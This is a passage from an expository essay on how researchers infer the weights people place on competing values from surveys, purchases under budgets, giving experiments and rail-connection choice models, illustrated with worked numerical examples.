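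Ghaderi and Kadziński improve on the rule by looking for patterns across people. If people who care a lot about the first few thousand euros tend to care less about later ones, the method uses this pattern to fill gaps in one person's answers. This greatly improved predictions for individuals, both in simulations and with real decision makers. The method helps to find the shape of each uᵢ, but each uᵢ is still a product of a weight and a grounding.

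### Asking people what matters to them

Since choices don't supply weights, a researcher could ask for them directly, and swing weighting does this in a way that fits the model. The researcher describes the worst possible job, with €30,000 and a 60-minute commute, and asks which improvement the person would make first, raising the salary to €50,000 or removing the commute. The person in the example removes the commute, so that change gets 100 points. If the person then gives the rise in salary 67 points, dividing each score by the total of 167 returns the weights, 0.6 for the commute and 0.4 for salary. Raiffa and Keeney (1975), in *Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives, Preferences and Value Tradeoffs*, the manuscript of an influential textbook, also treated weights as tied to the ranges of the outcomes.

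Bouyssou and Pirlot reject the simpler question of how important salary and commuting are as meaningless, because the model has no measure of importance separate from the value of particular changes. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, shows how relying on importance can go wrong. A buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and compares three cars that cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. Price is scored from 0 for the most expensive car to 10 for the cheapest, so a $200 difference covers the whole scale. The cheapest car wins easily, even though no other car does worse on fuel economy, performance or style.

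This would do no harm if people gave price less weight when prices were close together. Monat reviews eight studies of whether they do. Several use an index that is 0 if people ignore the range and 1 if they adjust fully to it. The index averaged 0.34 in von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*. In the experiments in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, it was 0.12 for direct ratings of importance, 0.62 for swing weights and between 0.63 and 0.78 for trade-offs. Only one of the eight studies, in which students compared flats, found sensitivity that Monat describes as relatively high.

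In the job example, the weight on salary should rise from 0.40 to 0.57 when the salary range widens to €70,000. Someone who made 12 per cent of this adjustment would raise it to 0.42. If they made no adjustment, a minute of commuting would count as €1,000 in the model instead of €500. The model would then recommend a job paying €38,000 with a 20-minute commute over one paying €50,000 with a 40-minute commute, even though this person prefers the €50,000 job.

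Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, suggest that participants already had a plausible range in mind and saw no reason to change their weights when the experimenters altered the options slightly. If so, "salary matters less than commuting" could be true of ordinary salaries and commutes. Building on this idea, Monat proposes that buyers set the ends of each scale from their own experience, such as $4,000 for an excellent television price and $6,000 for a terrible one. Their importance ratings could then serve as weights.

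The proposal turns an importance rating into something like a swing weight over a wider range, and it works only if the stated ends match the range the person had in mind. The evidence for that is weak, since Von Nitzsch and Weber found that weights based on people's intuitive ranges were no better than weights based on other ranges. Changing the order of the questions may not help either. *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight* tested a version of the analytic hierarchy process, which builds weights from pairwise comparisons of attributes, in which people evaluated the options first. The resulting weights responded to ranges much less than swing weights or trade-offs did.

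### Choosing between named values

Political scientists often ask people to compare values without mentioning any options. Jacoby (2011), in *Measuring Value Choices*, analysed a survey in which 812 Americans compared freedom, equality, economic security, morality and social order. Respondents saw every possible set of three values and marked the most and least important in each, so each pair of values appeared together in three sets.

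People do seem to have some stable sense of which values come first. About 84 per cent of respondents gave the same answer all three times for at least five of the ten pairs, and 70 per cent had preferences that formed a complete ranking, as did 88 per cent in an earlier survey with similar values. When 652 people ranked all five values after the election a few weeks later, the median correlation with their earlier choices was 0.70, although it was negative for about 12 per cent. The rankings also helped to predict whether people called themselves liberal or conservative.

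That sense is hard to convert into weights. The survey defined each value. Economic security, for example, meant a steady job, a decent income and a reasonable standard of living for everyone. The definitions make it more likely that respondents were thinking of the same things, but they don't specify how much of one value a person would give up for a given amount of another. Someone who ranks freedom first may still accept a small loss of freedom, such as compulsory pension contributions, for a large gain in security. To read the ranking as an order of weights, a researcher would have to assume a range for each value, such as a change from none of it to all of it. The same problem would arise if the person in the job example said that commuting matters more than salary. That statement fits the weights of 0.6 and 0.4 but not the weights for the wider range, even though the person's preferences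 are the same in both cases.

### Why add the values together

Perhaps the theory of rational choice settles the weights instead. A theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955 comes closest to doing so. Harsanyi wrote about combining the preferences of different people, but we can apply his argument to one person's values. It assumes that the person ranks gambles by expected utility, both overall and when judging by one value at a time. Expected utility is the average of the outcomes' scores, weighted by their probabilities. The argument also assumes a Pareto condition: if two gambles are equally good on every value, they are equally good overall, and if one gamble is better on some value and worse on none, it is better overall.

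The reason these assumptions lead to a sum is visible in a simple case. Suppose salary and commute each score 1 if good and 0 if bad, and compare two coin flips:

- **Gamble A** gives either a job that is good on both or a job that is bad on both.
- **Gamble B** gives either a good salary with a bad commute or a bad salary with a good commute.

Both gambles have an expected score of ½ on salary and ½ on commuting, so by the Pareto condition they are equally good overall. Expected utility then requires V(1,1) + V(0,0) = V(1,0) + V(0,1). Rearranging gives V(1,1) − V(0,1) = V(1,0) − V(0,0), so a better salary adds the same amount to V whether the commute is good or bad. Extending the argument to all gambles shows that V is a weighted sum of the salary and commuting scores, with positive weights.

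A person might reasonably prefer gamble B because it rules out a job that is bad in both respects. One could reply that this person has a third value, avoiding very bad jobs, that is missing from the list. Adding it may restore the weighted sum, but it also treats part of the rule for combining values as a value. We can't tell from choices alone which description is right. The same person may still rank jobs by a sum when no gambles are involved. Bouyssou and Pirlot note that, without risk, a sum of scores can always be rewritten as a product that gives the same ranking, but the two forms are no longer equivalent when the function has to produce expected utilities.

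Even someone who accepts every assumption learns little about the weights, so the trade-offs have to come from the person. The theorem requires the weights to be positive, which allows 0.99 and 0.01 as well as 0.4 and 0.6. Judging gambles by one value at a time fixes the scores on that value only up to a unit and a starting point, so the size of its weight depends on the unit chosen. If two values always rise in proportion, for instance because status depends only on pay, many pairs of weights on them give the same totals.

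### Two car buyers without names

The theory so far assumes that the researcher knows who gave each answer. But in the pooled kidney data, a mixture of people with different priorities could look like one person making trade-offs. In *Identifying two piecewise linear additive value functions from anonymous preference information*, Auriau, Belahcène and colleagues (2026) show that exact answers can separate two people even if the researcher doesn't know who gave which answer.

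The car example has two buyers of electric cars, the Traveler, who drives long distances, and the Commuter, who drives short ones. Each sees a €30,000 car that can go 200 km on one charge and says what price would make a 400 km car equally good. The researcher receives the answers €34,000 and €43,000 without knowing who gave which. Attributing the higher one to the Traveler would require a guess about what people want from a car. With n such questions, there are up to 2ⁿ ways to assign the answers to the buyers.

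Auriau and colleagues solve this by asking questions that overlap. They assume that each person's value function consists of straight segments that meet at points the researcher knows. Suppose two segments meet at 200 km, and every €1,000 is worth one unit to both buyers. Suppose the researcher also knows that going from 100 km to 200 km is worth 2 units to the Traveler and 10 to the Commuter, as in their example. The first pair of answers shows that going from 200 km to 400 km is worth 4 units to one buyer and 13 to the other. The researcher can then ask what price would make a 400 km car as good as a 100 km car that costs €30,000.

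| Who gave the higher first answer | Traveler's new answer | Commuter's new answer |
|---|---|---|
| Traveler | 30 + 2 + 13 = €45,000 | 30 + 10 + 4 = €44,000 |
| Commuter | 30 + 2 + 4 = €36,000 | 30 + 10 + 13 = €53,000 |

If the new answers are €44,000 and €45,000, the Traveler gave the higher first answer. If they are €36,000 and €53,000, the Commuter did. Either way, the researcher can tell who gave which answer without seeing a name. Auriau and colleagues prove that a finite number of questions like these can identify both people's functions on all attributes, one segment at a time. If the two buyers agree on every trade-off, it doesn't matter which answers are assigned to whom.

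The proof covers two people who answer without error. Auriau and colleagues leave open whether it extends to more people or to curves of any increasing shape. The proof also relies on a convention in which the researcher sets the value of the first segment of one attribute to one unit per step for both people. The results therefore show what each buyer would pay for a longer range, but not whether range matters more to the Traveler than to the Commuter on a common scale.

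## Spending and giving under a budget

Shoppers almost never say what price would make two baskets equally good, so a researcher sees only what they bought and what everything cost. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed a theory of the consumer based on such observations. If a household buys one basket when another would have cost no more, the purchase reveals that the household likes the first at least as much as the second. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) surveys the theory that grew out of this idea.

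### What a set of purchases can establish

Suppose a loaf of bread costs €1 and a piece of cheese €2. A household spends €10 on 2 loaves and 4 pieces of cheese, although 4 loaves and 2 pieces would have cost only €8. The next week the prices swap, and the household spends €10 on 4 loaves and 2 pieces of cheese, although the first week's basket would cost only €8. If the household prefers more to less, no single ranking of baskets can explain both purchases.

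The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, rules out such reversals and also longer cycles, in which the household reveals that it likes A at least as much as B, B at least as much as C, and C strictly more than A. A household with a stable ranking always satisfies GARP. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved the converse, that if a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP, the household could have been maximising an overall score that rises with every good. Without the assumption that more is better, any purchases would fit a household that is indifferent between all baskets, so the theorem would be trivial.

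Afriat's proof also shows how to build the score. For each purchase t, the researcher looks for a number uₜ and a positive number λₜ such that, for every other purchase s,

uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ × (cost of basket s at the prices of t − amount spent at t).

A second household buys 4 loaves and 3 pieces of cheese in the first week, and 3 loaves and 4 pieces in the second. Each week it spends €10, and the other week's basket would have cost €11. Setting both u's to 0 and both λ's to 1 satisfies the inequalities. The score of a basket with b loaves and c pieces of cheese is then the smaller of b + 2c − 10 and 2b + c − 10.

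Other scores also fit both weeks. One is the sum of −b^(−1.41) and −c^(−1.41), which gives bread and cheese equal weights. Its predictions differ from the earlier score's for a third week, in which bread costs €1, cheese costs €1.50 and the household again spends €10. The earlier score predicts 4 loaves and 4 pieces of cheese, and this one predicts about 4.4 loaves and 3.7 pieces. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) notes that many utility functions may be consistent with the same finite dataset.

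Purchases that satisfy GARP therefore show only that some overall score exists, like the driver's catch-all value in the first section. They also cannot show whether extra bread matters less to a household that already has plenty, because Afriat's score can always be chosen so that it does. Quah and Tang (2026), in *Revealed Convex Preference*, identify further settings, including some with infinitely many observations, where the related assumption of convex preferences adds nothing testable.

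### From prices to trade-offs

Researchers can learn more if they assume a weighted sum. Let each good serve one value, so that a household with xᵢ units of good i has a total score of Σ wᵢgᵢ(xᵢ). One more euro buys 1/pᵢ units of a good with price pᵢ. It therefore raises the total by about wᵢgᵢ′(xᵢ)/pᵢ, where gᵢ′ is the slope of the grounding. If a euro added more when spent on food than on heating, the household could do better by moving a euro from heating to food. At the best affordable basket, the last euro must add the same amount λ everywhere:

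wᵢgᵢ′(xᵢ) = λpᵢ

This holds for goods the household buys, provided the scores are smooth and flatten as quantities rise. The number λ is the gain from one more euro of income, and *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference* (2019) describes the λₜ in Afriat's inequalities the same way.

Nobody observes λ, but dividing the equation for one good by the equation for another removes it:

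w₁g₁′(x₁) / w₂g₂′(x₂) = p₁/p₂

The left side is the marginal rate of substitution. If a loaf costs €2 and a unit of heating €1, a household that buys both would give up about two units of heating for one more loaf. A single budget identifies only this rate. Food may have twice the weight of heating, or the two may have equal weights while another loaf adds twice as much to the food score as another unit of heating adds to the heating score.

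Changes in prices and income reveal the trade-off at other baskets. Suppose the household buys 5 loaves when a loaf costs as much as 2 units of heating, and 6 loaves when a loaf costs as much as 1.5, with 10 units of heating both times. The slope of the food score is then a quarter lower at 6 loaves than at 5. The weight on food cancels out of this comparison, so the researcher learns the shape of the grounding. With enough such changes, the researcher can recover each product wᵢgᵢ up to a common unit and a separate starting point for each, as with the exact answers about jobs. Dividing the product into a weight and a grounding still requires a convention.

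### Whether food has a score of its own

The derivation assumed that the food score depends only on food. A weaker assumption allows any rule for combining that score with other goods. Echenique (2014), in *Testing for separability is hard*, writes the total as v(u(z), o), where z lists the quantities of one group of goods and o those of all the others. If z is food, u could be the grounding of a value such as nourishment, and v the aggregation that weighs nourishment against everything else. Economists call such preferences weakly separable.

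Researchers can test weak separability because it implies that a household buys the best food basket it can for whatever it spends on food, so its food purchases must satisfy GARP on their own. The first household's purchases of bread and cheese did not. But suppose it also bought 1 unit of heating in the first week and 5 in the second, at €1 a unit. It spent €11 in total in the first week, when the second week's full basket would have cost €8 + €5 = €13. The household could not have afforded that basket, so its full purchases satisfy GARP. Some overall score therefore fits the purchases, but not one that includes a separate score for food. Perhaps the family wants different meals in a cold week, in which case what counts as "nourishment" depends on the heating.

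Passing the food-only check is necessary for separable preferences but not sufficient, because the food score must also fit the choices between food and other goods. Hal Varian worked out the full conditions in 1983, which involve polynomial inequalities in several unknowns. Echenique proves that deciding whether purchases are consistent with separable preferences is NP-complete, even with only nine goods, and computer scientists widely regard such problems as intractable for large datasets. Cherchye and colleagues turned Varian's test into an integer programme, which makes it usable on some datasets. *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (2022) avoids the problem by working with the household's whole demand function. Under certain conditions, preferences are weakly separable exactly when substitution between the groups corresponds to how purchases in each group respond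 to income.

A sum of concave scores is a stronger assumption but easier to check. Each good then has its own version of Afriat's inequalities, with the same λₜ for all goods, and the unknowns enter only linearly.

Echenique notes that economists assume separability nearly everywhere and almost never test it. A study of supermarket purchases, for example, ignores how much people work and save. Even if it holds, weak separability gives only a ranking of food baskets. When u is positive, replacing it with its square leaves the household's choices unchanged if v takes the square root first. The household's purchases can therefore support a grounding for nourishment in the sense of a ranking, but they don't give its weight.

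### How a low income mimics different values

Consider a household with the utility function

0.2 ln(food − 50) + 0.8 ln(other),

where food and other goods both cost €1 a unit. The household needs 50 units of food before anything else counts. It buys those first and then spends 20 per cent of the remaining money on food and 80 per cent on other goods.

| Income | Food | Other goods | Share spent on food | Gain from one more euro (λ) |
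|---|---|---|---|---|
| €100 | 50 + 0.2 × 50 = 60 | 40 | 60% | 0.020 |
| €1,000 | 50 + 0.2 × 950 = 240 | 760 | 24% | 0.001 |

The weights are 0.2 and 0.8 in both rows. A researcher who left out the minimum and fitted w ln(food) + (1 − w) ln(other) would estimate a weight on food of 0.60 for the poor household and 0.24 for the rich one. The researcher would conclude that poor people care more about food, although the two households differ only in income.

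Observing both incomes helps. The household spends 20 cents of each extra euro on food, which matches the weight of 0.2, and the minimum of €50 then follows from the amounts. But this result depends on the assumed functional form. A household with no minimum, whose weight on food is 0.2 + 40/income, would buy the same baskets at every income above €50.

A change in prices can distinguish the two. If food costs €2 a unit and income is €200, the household with a minimum spends €100 on its first 50 units and a fifth of the rest on food, for a total of €120. The household with the changing weight gives food a weight of 0.4, so it spends €80. This test works only if the changing weight depends on income alone. If it can also depend on prices, it can match any purchases.

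The same ambiguity affects experiments. In *When resources run short*, participants who received less money spent less on punishing others. Varying the amounts to create scarcity may also have changed the relative cost of punishing. According to the paper, part of the drop may be an ordinary income effect. If so, the participants with less money may have cared just as much about punishing wrongdoers but had more pressing uses for their money.

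### Sharing money with a stranger

Choices under a budget can also show how people trade their own gain against someone else's. Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, asked 176 economics students to divide tokens between themselves and another, anonymous student. Each token was worth between one and four points, often more to one student than to the other, and each point paid 10 cents. If a token was worth 3 points to the giver and 1 to the recipient, the giver gave up 3 points for each point the recipient got. Most participants faced eight such budgets, and a last group faced 11. The experimenters picked one decision at random and paid it out.

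Only 18 of the 176 students broke any of the revealed preference axioms, compared with about 78 per cent of simulated students who chose at random on the eight budgets. To measure how severe these violations were, Andreoni and Miller used an index of how far the budgets must shrink before the violations disappear. An index of 0.95 means that shrinking every budget by 5 per cent is enough. Only three students scored below 0.95, and 14 of the 18 would have satisfied GARP after an arbitrarily small change in their choices.

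About 43 per cent of the students followed one of three simple rules exactly:

- 40 kept everything.
- 25 always gave both people the same payoff.
- 11 gave the tokens to whichever person they were worth more to, which makes the total payoff as large as possible.

Andreoni and Miller conclude that people disagree about what fairness means as well as about how much they care about it. An ordinary giving experiment, in which each dollar given costs the giver a dollar, would hide much of this disagreement. When tokens were worth the same to both people, every division gave the same total, so the 11 people who maximised the total had no reason under that rule to prefer one division. Six of them kept everything and looked selfish, while three divided the tokens evenly and looked as if they cared about equality.

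Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2005), in *Individual Preferences for Giving*, collected more choices from each person. Their 76 students at Berkeley each made 50 decisions by clicking a point on a graph. Only eight never violated GARP, and all eight kept everything for themselves. But 54 scored above 0.90 on the same index and 41 scored above 0.95, while only 12 of 25,000 simulated subjects choosing at random scored above 0.90. With only eight budgets, as in the earlier experiment, random choosers averaged 0.91, so high scores there are weaker evidence of consistency than they seem.

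Twenty of the 76 students kept everything. Only two maximised the total payoff and two kept payoffs nearly equal, perhaps because following a rule exactly is harder over 50 decisions. Fisman and colleagues fitted individual curves for 45 students, leaving out those who kept nearly everything or chose very inconsistently. About half of the 45 leaned towards raising the total, and nearly a third leaned towards reducing the difference in payoffs.

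The published version of the paper, Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2007), added budgets to divide among three people. These show how someone trades off the payoffs of two others, which helps separate that person's idea of fairness from their concern for themselves.

### The weight on oneself

Both research teams used a formula known as constant elasticity of substitution, or CES. If s is the giver's own payoff and o the other person's, the score is

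U = [a·s^ρ + (1 − a)·o^ρ]^(1/ρ).

The weight on self is a, and ρ describes how a payoff's value changes as it grows. With ρ = 1 the person cares about a weighted total, and as ρ becomes very negative the person cares only about the smaller payoff. At ρ = 0 the formula becomes a weighted sum of logarithms. The rule for equal last euros then gives

s/o = [a/(1 − a) × (price of giving / price of keeping)]^(1/(1 − ρ)).

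If someone keeps $2 for every $1 they give when the prices are equal, the formula implies a/(1 − a) = 2^(1 − ρ). Many pairs of a and ρ satisfy this equation, and the table shows three of them.

| ρ | Weight on self | Kept per $1 given, equal prices | Kept per $1 given, keeping costs twice as much | Price of keeping, relative to giving, at which payoffs are equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.59 | $2 | $0.50 | 1.41 |
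| 0 | 0.67 | $2 | $1 | 2 |
| −1 | 0.80 | $2 | $1.41 | 4 |

Choices at equal prices would not separate the three rows, however many there were and even if the amount to be divided varied, but one choice at the doubled price does. The person with ρ = 0.5 shifts towards the recipient, whose payoff is now cheaper, while the person with ρ = −1 stays closer to the original division.

The last column shows how to find the weight without knowing ρ. If the same curve applies to both payoffs, its slopes are equal whenever the payoffs are equal, so they cancel from the equation for the marginal rate of substitution, and the ratio of the weights equals the ratio of the prices. If keeping costs four times as much as giving and someone chooses equal payoffs, the weight on their own payoff is 4/5 = 0.80. The method fails for people who insist on equal payoffs at any price, because many weights fit their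 behaviour.

People can have a lower estimated weight on self than others and still keep more money. Andreoni and Miller estimated the formula for groups whose choices only roughly followed one of the rules. The group closest to equal payoffs had a weight on self of 0.65, while the group closest to maximising the total had a weight of 0.58. But at equal prices, the first group kept $1.60 for every dollar given and the second kept $2.54. Which group is more selfish depends on whether selfishness means the estimated weight or the share kept at equal prices.

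This method works because both payoffs are in dollars, so measuring both in cents leaves the weight unchanged. The driver's time and fuel in the first section had no common unit. Money can serve as one in other comparisons. *Preference Regression* (Caradonna, 2023) shows that the compensation needed to make two options equally good measures the difference in their total scores, as long as adding the same amount of money to both never reverses a preference. The household with the food minimum does not meet this condition, because its willingness to pay for food changes with its income. An extra euro adds 19 times as much to its score at an income of €100 as at €1,000.

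Even when keeping and giving are both measured in dollars, the weight a person appears to put on themselves depends on how much good they think the money will do. Suppose the person with ρ = 0.5 believes that each dollar does the recipient twice as much good as it does them. Their weight on self is 0.59 measured in dollars but 0.67 measured in good done, because part of their apparent generosity comes from their belief about the recipient. To separate generosity from that belief, a researcher could tell people how well off the recipient is or ask what they assumed.

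### Whether scarcity makes people more consistent

All these inferences require fairly stable choices, but psychologists have found many ways to shift choices with irrelevant details. In *Scarcity Frames Value*, Shah, Shafir and Mullainathan (2015) asked whether having little money protects people from such shifts. They reasoned that people short of money think about what else they would have to give up to buy something, and that irrelevant details don't change this comparison.

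In one study, 151 people imagined lying on a beach while a friend offered to bring them a beer. They said how much they would pay if the friend bought it from a fancy hotel or a run-down grocery store. The beer and the beach were the same either way.

| Participants | Beer from the hotel | Beer from the store |
|---|---|---|
| Higher income | $6.09 | $4.21 |
| Lower income | $4.44 | $5.37 |

Only the higher-income group offered significantly different prices for beer from the hotel and from the store. A researcher who asked only about the hotel would conclude that richer people value the beer more, and one who asked only about the store would conclude the opposite. The pattern was similar but weaker in a national sample of 1,898 people, where higher-income participants offered $1.34 more for the hotel's beer than for the store's, and lower-income participants offered $0.50 more.

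In another study, people said whether they would travel 30 minutes to save $50 on a tablet computer. Among higher-income participants, 86 per cent said they would when the tablet cost $300, and 58 per cent when it cost $1,000. Among lower-income participants, the figures were 78 and 67 per cent, but the two groups differed less in the national sample. Dieters were also more consistent than other people when judging how fattening a portion of chips was. Shah and colleagues found no such advantage in three other tests, including one of whether an arbitrary number affects how much people will pay.

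Richer and poorer people differ in more than money, so most of these studies cannot show that scarcity itself caused the difference. One small experiment created scarcity by giving some players less time in a quiz. O'Donnell, Dev and colleagues (2021) repeated it online as one of 20 scarcity studies in *Empirical audit and review and an assessment of evidentiary value in research*, and did not find a significant effect. Their 2022 correction gives a correlation of 0.09, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.05 to 0.22, which doesn't rule out a modest effect. Only four of the 20 repeated studies gave significant results, and most of those four were about financial decisions.

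The studies of income have held up better. In a preregistered study of 3,442 people, *Scarcity improves economic valuations when cognitively salient*, Isler, Yilmaz and Dulleck (2023) tested the beer and computer scenarios. The irrelevant details tended to matter less to people with lower incomes, particularly when they were thinking about scarcity. FORRT's record for *Scarcity Frames Value* also lists a successful replication by students.

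A study of farmers in Zambia gives better evidence about causes. In *Poor and Rational*, Fehr, Fink and Jack (2022) gave farmers a household item at random and offered to exchange it for another of similar value. If the starting item made no difference, about half should have traded. Fehr reports in *Poverty, Seasonal Scarcity and Exchange Asymmetries*, an earlier account of the study, that only 34 per cent did. Farmers were less reluctant to trade when money was tighter. The study used several sources of variation in the farmers' finances and, according to IZA's *Poor and Rational* (2022), was part of a randomised trial of access to credit. Fehr and colleagues' explanation is that the same decision matters more to a poorer household. In this setting, choices made under scarcity may be better evidence about trade-offs.

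### Sen's objection

The economist Amartya Sen objected that choices do not reveal preferences unless we already know what the chooser is trying to do. In one of his examples, a guest who would like an apple politely refuses the last one in the basket, but takes one when there are two. Someone who saw only these choices would conclude that the guest has contradictory preferences between an apple and nothing.

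One reply is to describe the options more fully. Taking the last apple is rude and taking one of two is not, so a guest who declines the first and accepts the second faces different options and chooses consistently. But if every change in the menu creates new options, no choice can contradict another, and a test such as GARP can't detect inconsistency. The researcher has to decide in advance which features of a menu may matter, which partly means deciding what grounds values such as politeness.

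Sen also distinguished sympathy from commitment. One person may give a stranger $3 out of sympathy, because she feels better when the stranger does well, while another gives $3 out of commitment, because she believes it is right, and may expect to be worse off for it. Their choices are identical, so the formula assigns both the same weight on the stranger's payoff. Defenders of revealed preference can reply that a utility function only summarises people's choices, not their motives. Such a summary is enough to forecast how the two will divide money under similar conditions, but not to say how much either of them cares about the stranger.

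List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, let some participants take money from the other person as well as give it. Far fewer people gave when they could also take, although they could still give the same amounts. Giving nothing may look selfish when people can only give, but restrained when they could have taken. Andreoni and Miller report a similar effect of privacy. Their students gave away 23 per cent of the money at equal prices, compared with averages of 9 and 15 per cent in two earlier experiments where not even the experimenters could tell who gave what. They therefore treat preferences as fixed only within one setting and expect them to shift with features such as anonymity. A researcher who varied both the price of giving and the degree of privacy could estimate how much giving depends on being seen.

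## Swiss train passengers choosing between two connections

Household purchases reveal new trade-offs only when prices or incomes change. Transport researchers therefore often design the trade-offs themselves and ask people to choose. Axhausen, Hess and colleagues (2008), in *Income and distance elasticities of values of travel time savings*, describe a survey of this type in Switzerland. They recruited people through the Swiss Federal Railways' regular passenger survey, took a trip that each person had recently made, and varied its details up and down to create pairs of options. One example offered rail passengers these two connections:

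| | Connection 1 | Connection 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fare | 20 francs | 23 francs |
| Travel time | 40 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Headway (time between trains) | 15 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Interchanges | 1 | 0 |

Apollo, a software package for modelling choices, includes survey answers from 388 rail passengers. Each chose between two connections nine times, for a total of 3,492 choices. The journeys lasted 2 to 389 minutes and averaged about 53, and the average fare was about 20 francs. The full survey, which also covered car and bus trips, had a response rate of 53 per cent. Men, employees and people with more education were overrepresented, so the results may not hold for Swiss travellers in general.

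Governments use such surveys to estimate the value of travel time, which is how much people would pay to save an hour. If a new line saves passengers a million hours a year, this figure largely determines whether the line is worth its cost. Axhausen and colleagues produced their estimates for the official Swiss guidelines on such calculations.

### From tastes to probabilities

The usual model scores each connection with a weighted sum:

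V = w₁ × time + w₂ × fare + w₃ × headway + w₄ × interchanges

Choice modellers call the weights "tastes". They are negative here because passengers dislike all four attributes. In this model, each attribute counts separately, and every extra minute counts as much as the last.

Passengers do not always pick the connection with the higher score. The model therefore adds a random term sε to each score, which stands for everything the researcher does not observe, such as a passenger's mood or a misread number. The noise scale s sets how large these random terms are. The passenger picks connection 1 if V₁ + sε₁ is greater than V₂ + sε₂, or equivalently if

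ε₂ − ε₁ < (V₁ − V₂) / s.

In a logit model, the two ε's are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, which looks like a bell curve with a longer tail on the right. The difference between two such draws is less than any number z with probability 1 / (1 + e^−z). Putting (V₁ − V₂) / s in place of z gives

P(1 over 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(V₁ − V₂)/s).

This is the Bradley–Terry formula from the first section with the noise scale s written out. In the exponent, the difference in time between the connections has the coefficient w₁/s, the difference in fare has w₂/s, and so on. Because s appears only as the divisor of a taste w, even unlimited answers would determine only the coefficients β = w/s. Software normally sets s to 1. Hess and Rose point out in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?* that this is just another way of saying that the data cannot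 separate w from s.

### Twice the care or half the noise

Suppose passenger A has coefficients of −0.05 per minute and −0.10 per franc, and passenger B has −0.10 and −0.20. B may care twice as much about both time and money, or may have the same tastes as A but choose with half as much randomness.

| Passenger | Taste for a minute | Taste for a franc | Noise scale | Coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
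| A | −0.05 | −0.10 | 1 | −0.05, −0.10 |
| B, if B cares twice as much | −0.10 | −0.20 | 1 | −0.10, −0.20 |
| B, if B is half as random | −0.05 | −0.10 | 0.5 | −0.10, −0.20 |

Both descriptions of B predict the same probability for every pair of connections. Asking B the same question many times would not show which description is right, because someone who cares more and someone who is less easily distracted would answer equally consistently.

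The ratio of the two coefficients does not have this problem. Dividing w₁/s by w₂/s cancels the noise scale, so for both passengers a minute is worth 0.05 / 0.10 = 0.10 / 0.20 = 0.5 francs, or 30 francs an hour. This can be seen in their choices when one connection is 30 minutes faster but costs more:

| Extra fare for the faster connection | A picks it | B picks it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 francs | 73% | 88% |
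| 15 francs | 50% | 50% |
| 25 francs | 27% | 12% |

At a price of 15 francs, the extra cost exactly offsets the time saved, so each passenger is equally likely to choose either connection. The ratio of the coefficients determines this price, and their size determines how sharply the passengers' choices change around it.

The sizes of the coefficients still matter for forecasts. If the extra fare rises from 5 to 15 francs, the share of A's trips on the faster connection falls by 23 percentage points and the share of B's by 38. This forecast is the same under either explanation of B's coefficients, as long as B's noise stays the same. If a new app made fares and times easier to compare and halved everyone's noise, A's coefficients would double to match B's old ones, and B's would double too. To predict this, a researcher would have to know how the app affects noise, which they cannot learn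 from the original survey.

### Estimating in francs

Because the ratio is what most studies need, many researchers write it into the model:

V/s = β_fare × (fare + v × time + …)

Everything in brackets is now in francs, and v is the value of a minute. For passenger A, β_fare is −0.10 and v is 0.5. Researchers call this working in willingness-to-pay space. *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space* (Hess, 2026) shows that it is the same model in different units. If everyone has the same coefficients, both versions fit the data equally well and give the same values of time with the same standard errors. The main benefit is convenience, since the software reports v directly, but the search for the best fit becomes more sensitive to its starting values.

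When the model is written in francs, the fare coefficient β_fare is still estimated, and it still combines a taste for money with the noise scale. Some researchers say that this version sets the coefficient to one, or call it the "scale parameter", but Hess rejects both descriptions.

The distinction matters when comparing passengers with different incomes. Suppose a richer passenger values an hour at 60 francs, while A values it at 30. A franc may matter half as much to the richer passenger as to A, which makes the time and cost coefficients both −0.05, or a minute may matter twice as much, which makes them both −0.10. Hess notes that these models predict different choices even though they give the same value of time. But that comparison assumes that everyone's choices are equally random. If the richer passenger's choices could be twice as random as A's, the second pair of coefficients would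 also shrink to −0.05, and no choice could distinguish the two explanations. The survey would then show that richer passengers pay more to save time, but not whether they care less about money or more about time.

The value of time is also a single number only if the score is linear in time and money. Many models use the logarithm of the fare, so one franc matters less on an expensive ticket. In an example from Hess, a traveller with a fare of 10 would pay 0.2 per minute for a very small saving. For a saving of half an hour, the same traveller would pay 8.2 rather than 6 (30 times 0.2), because each further unit of money matters less as the fare rises.

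### Passengers who differ

So far, each passenger's coefficients have been known. But nine choices are too few to estimate them precisely for one person, so researchers usually estimate how the coefficients vary across the group. In an example published with Apollo (2025), Stephane Hess fitted a model with two types of passenger to the Swiss data. The model estimates that about half of the passengers belong to each type, without assigning anyone to a type in advance.

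| Coefficient | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 1 ÷ type 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minute of travel | −0.216 | −0.038 | 5.7 |
| Franc | −0.793 | −0.051 | 15.5 |
| Minute of headway | −0.055 | −0.035 | 1.6 |
| Interchange | −2.774 | −0.627 | 4.4 |

Dividing the time coefficients by the fare coefficients gives a value of time of about 16 francs an hour for type 1 and 44 francs an hour for type 2. Avoiding an interchange is worth about 3.50 francs to type 1 and 12.30 francs to type 2.

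If the types differed only in noise, the four ratios in the last column would be the same. They differ, so type 1 must care more about money relative to the other attributes. Type 1 passengers may also choose less randomly, but we can't tell from their values in francs, because dividing all their coefficients by two or by five would leave those values unchanged.

A mixed logit model lets coefficients differ between passengers. The researcher assumes a shape for their distribution, such as a lognormal, which keeps every coefficient negative and allows a few to be very large in magnitude. For each possible set of coefficients, the model multiplies the probabilities of a passenger's nine choices, then averages the product over the distribution. Having nine choices from each passenger helps because someone who pays for a faster connection on one card will probably do so on the next.

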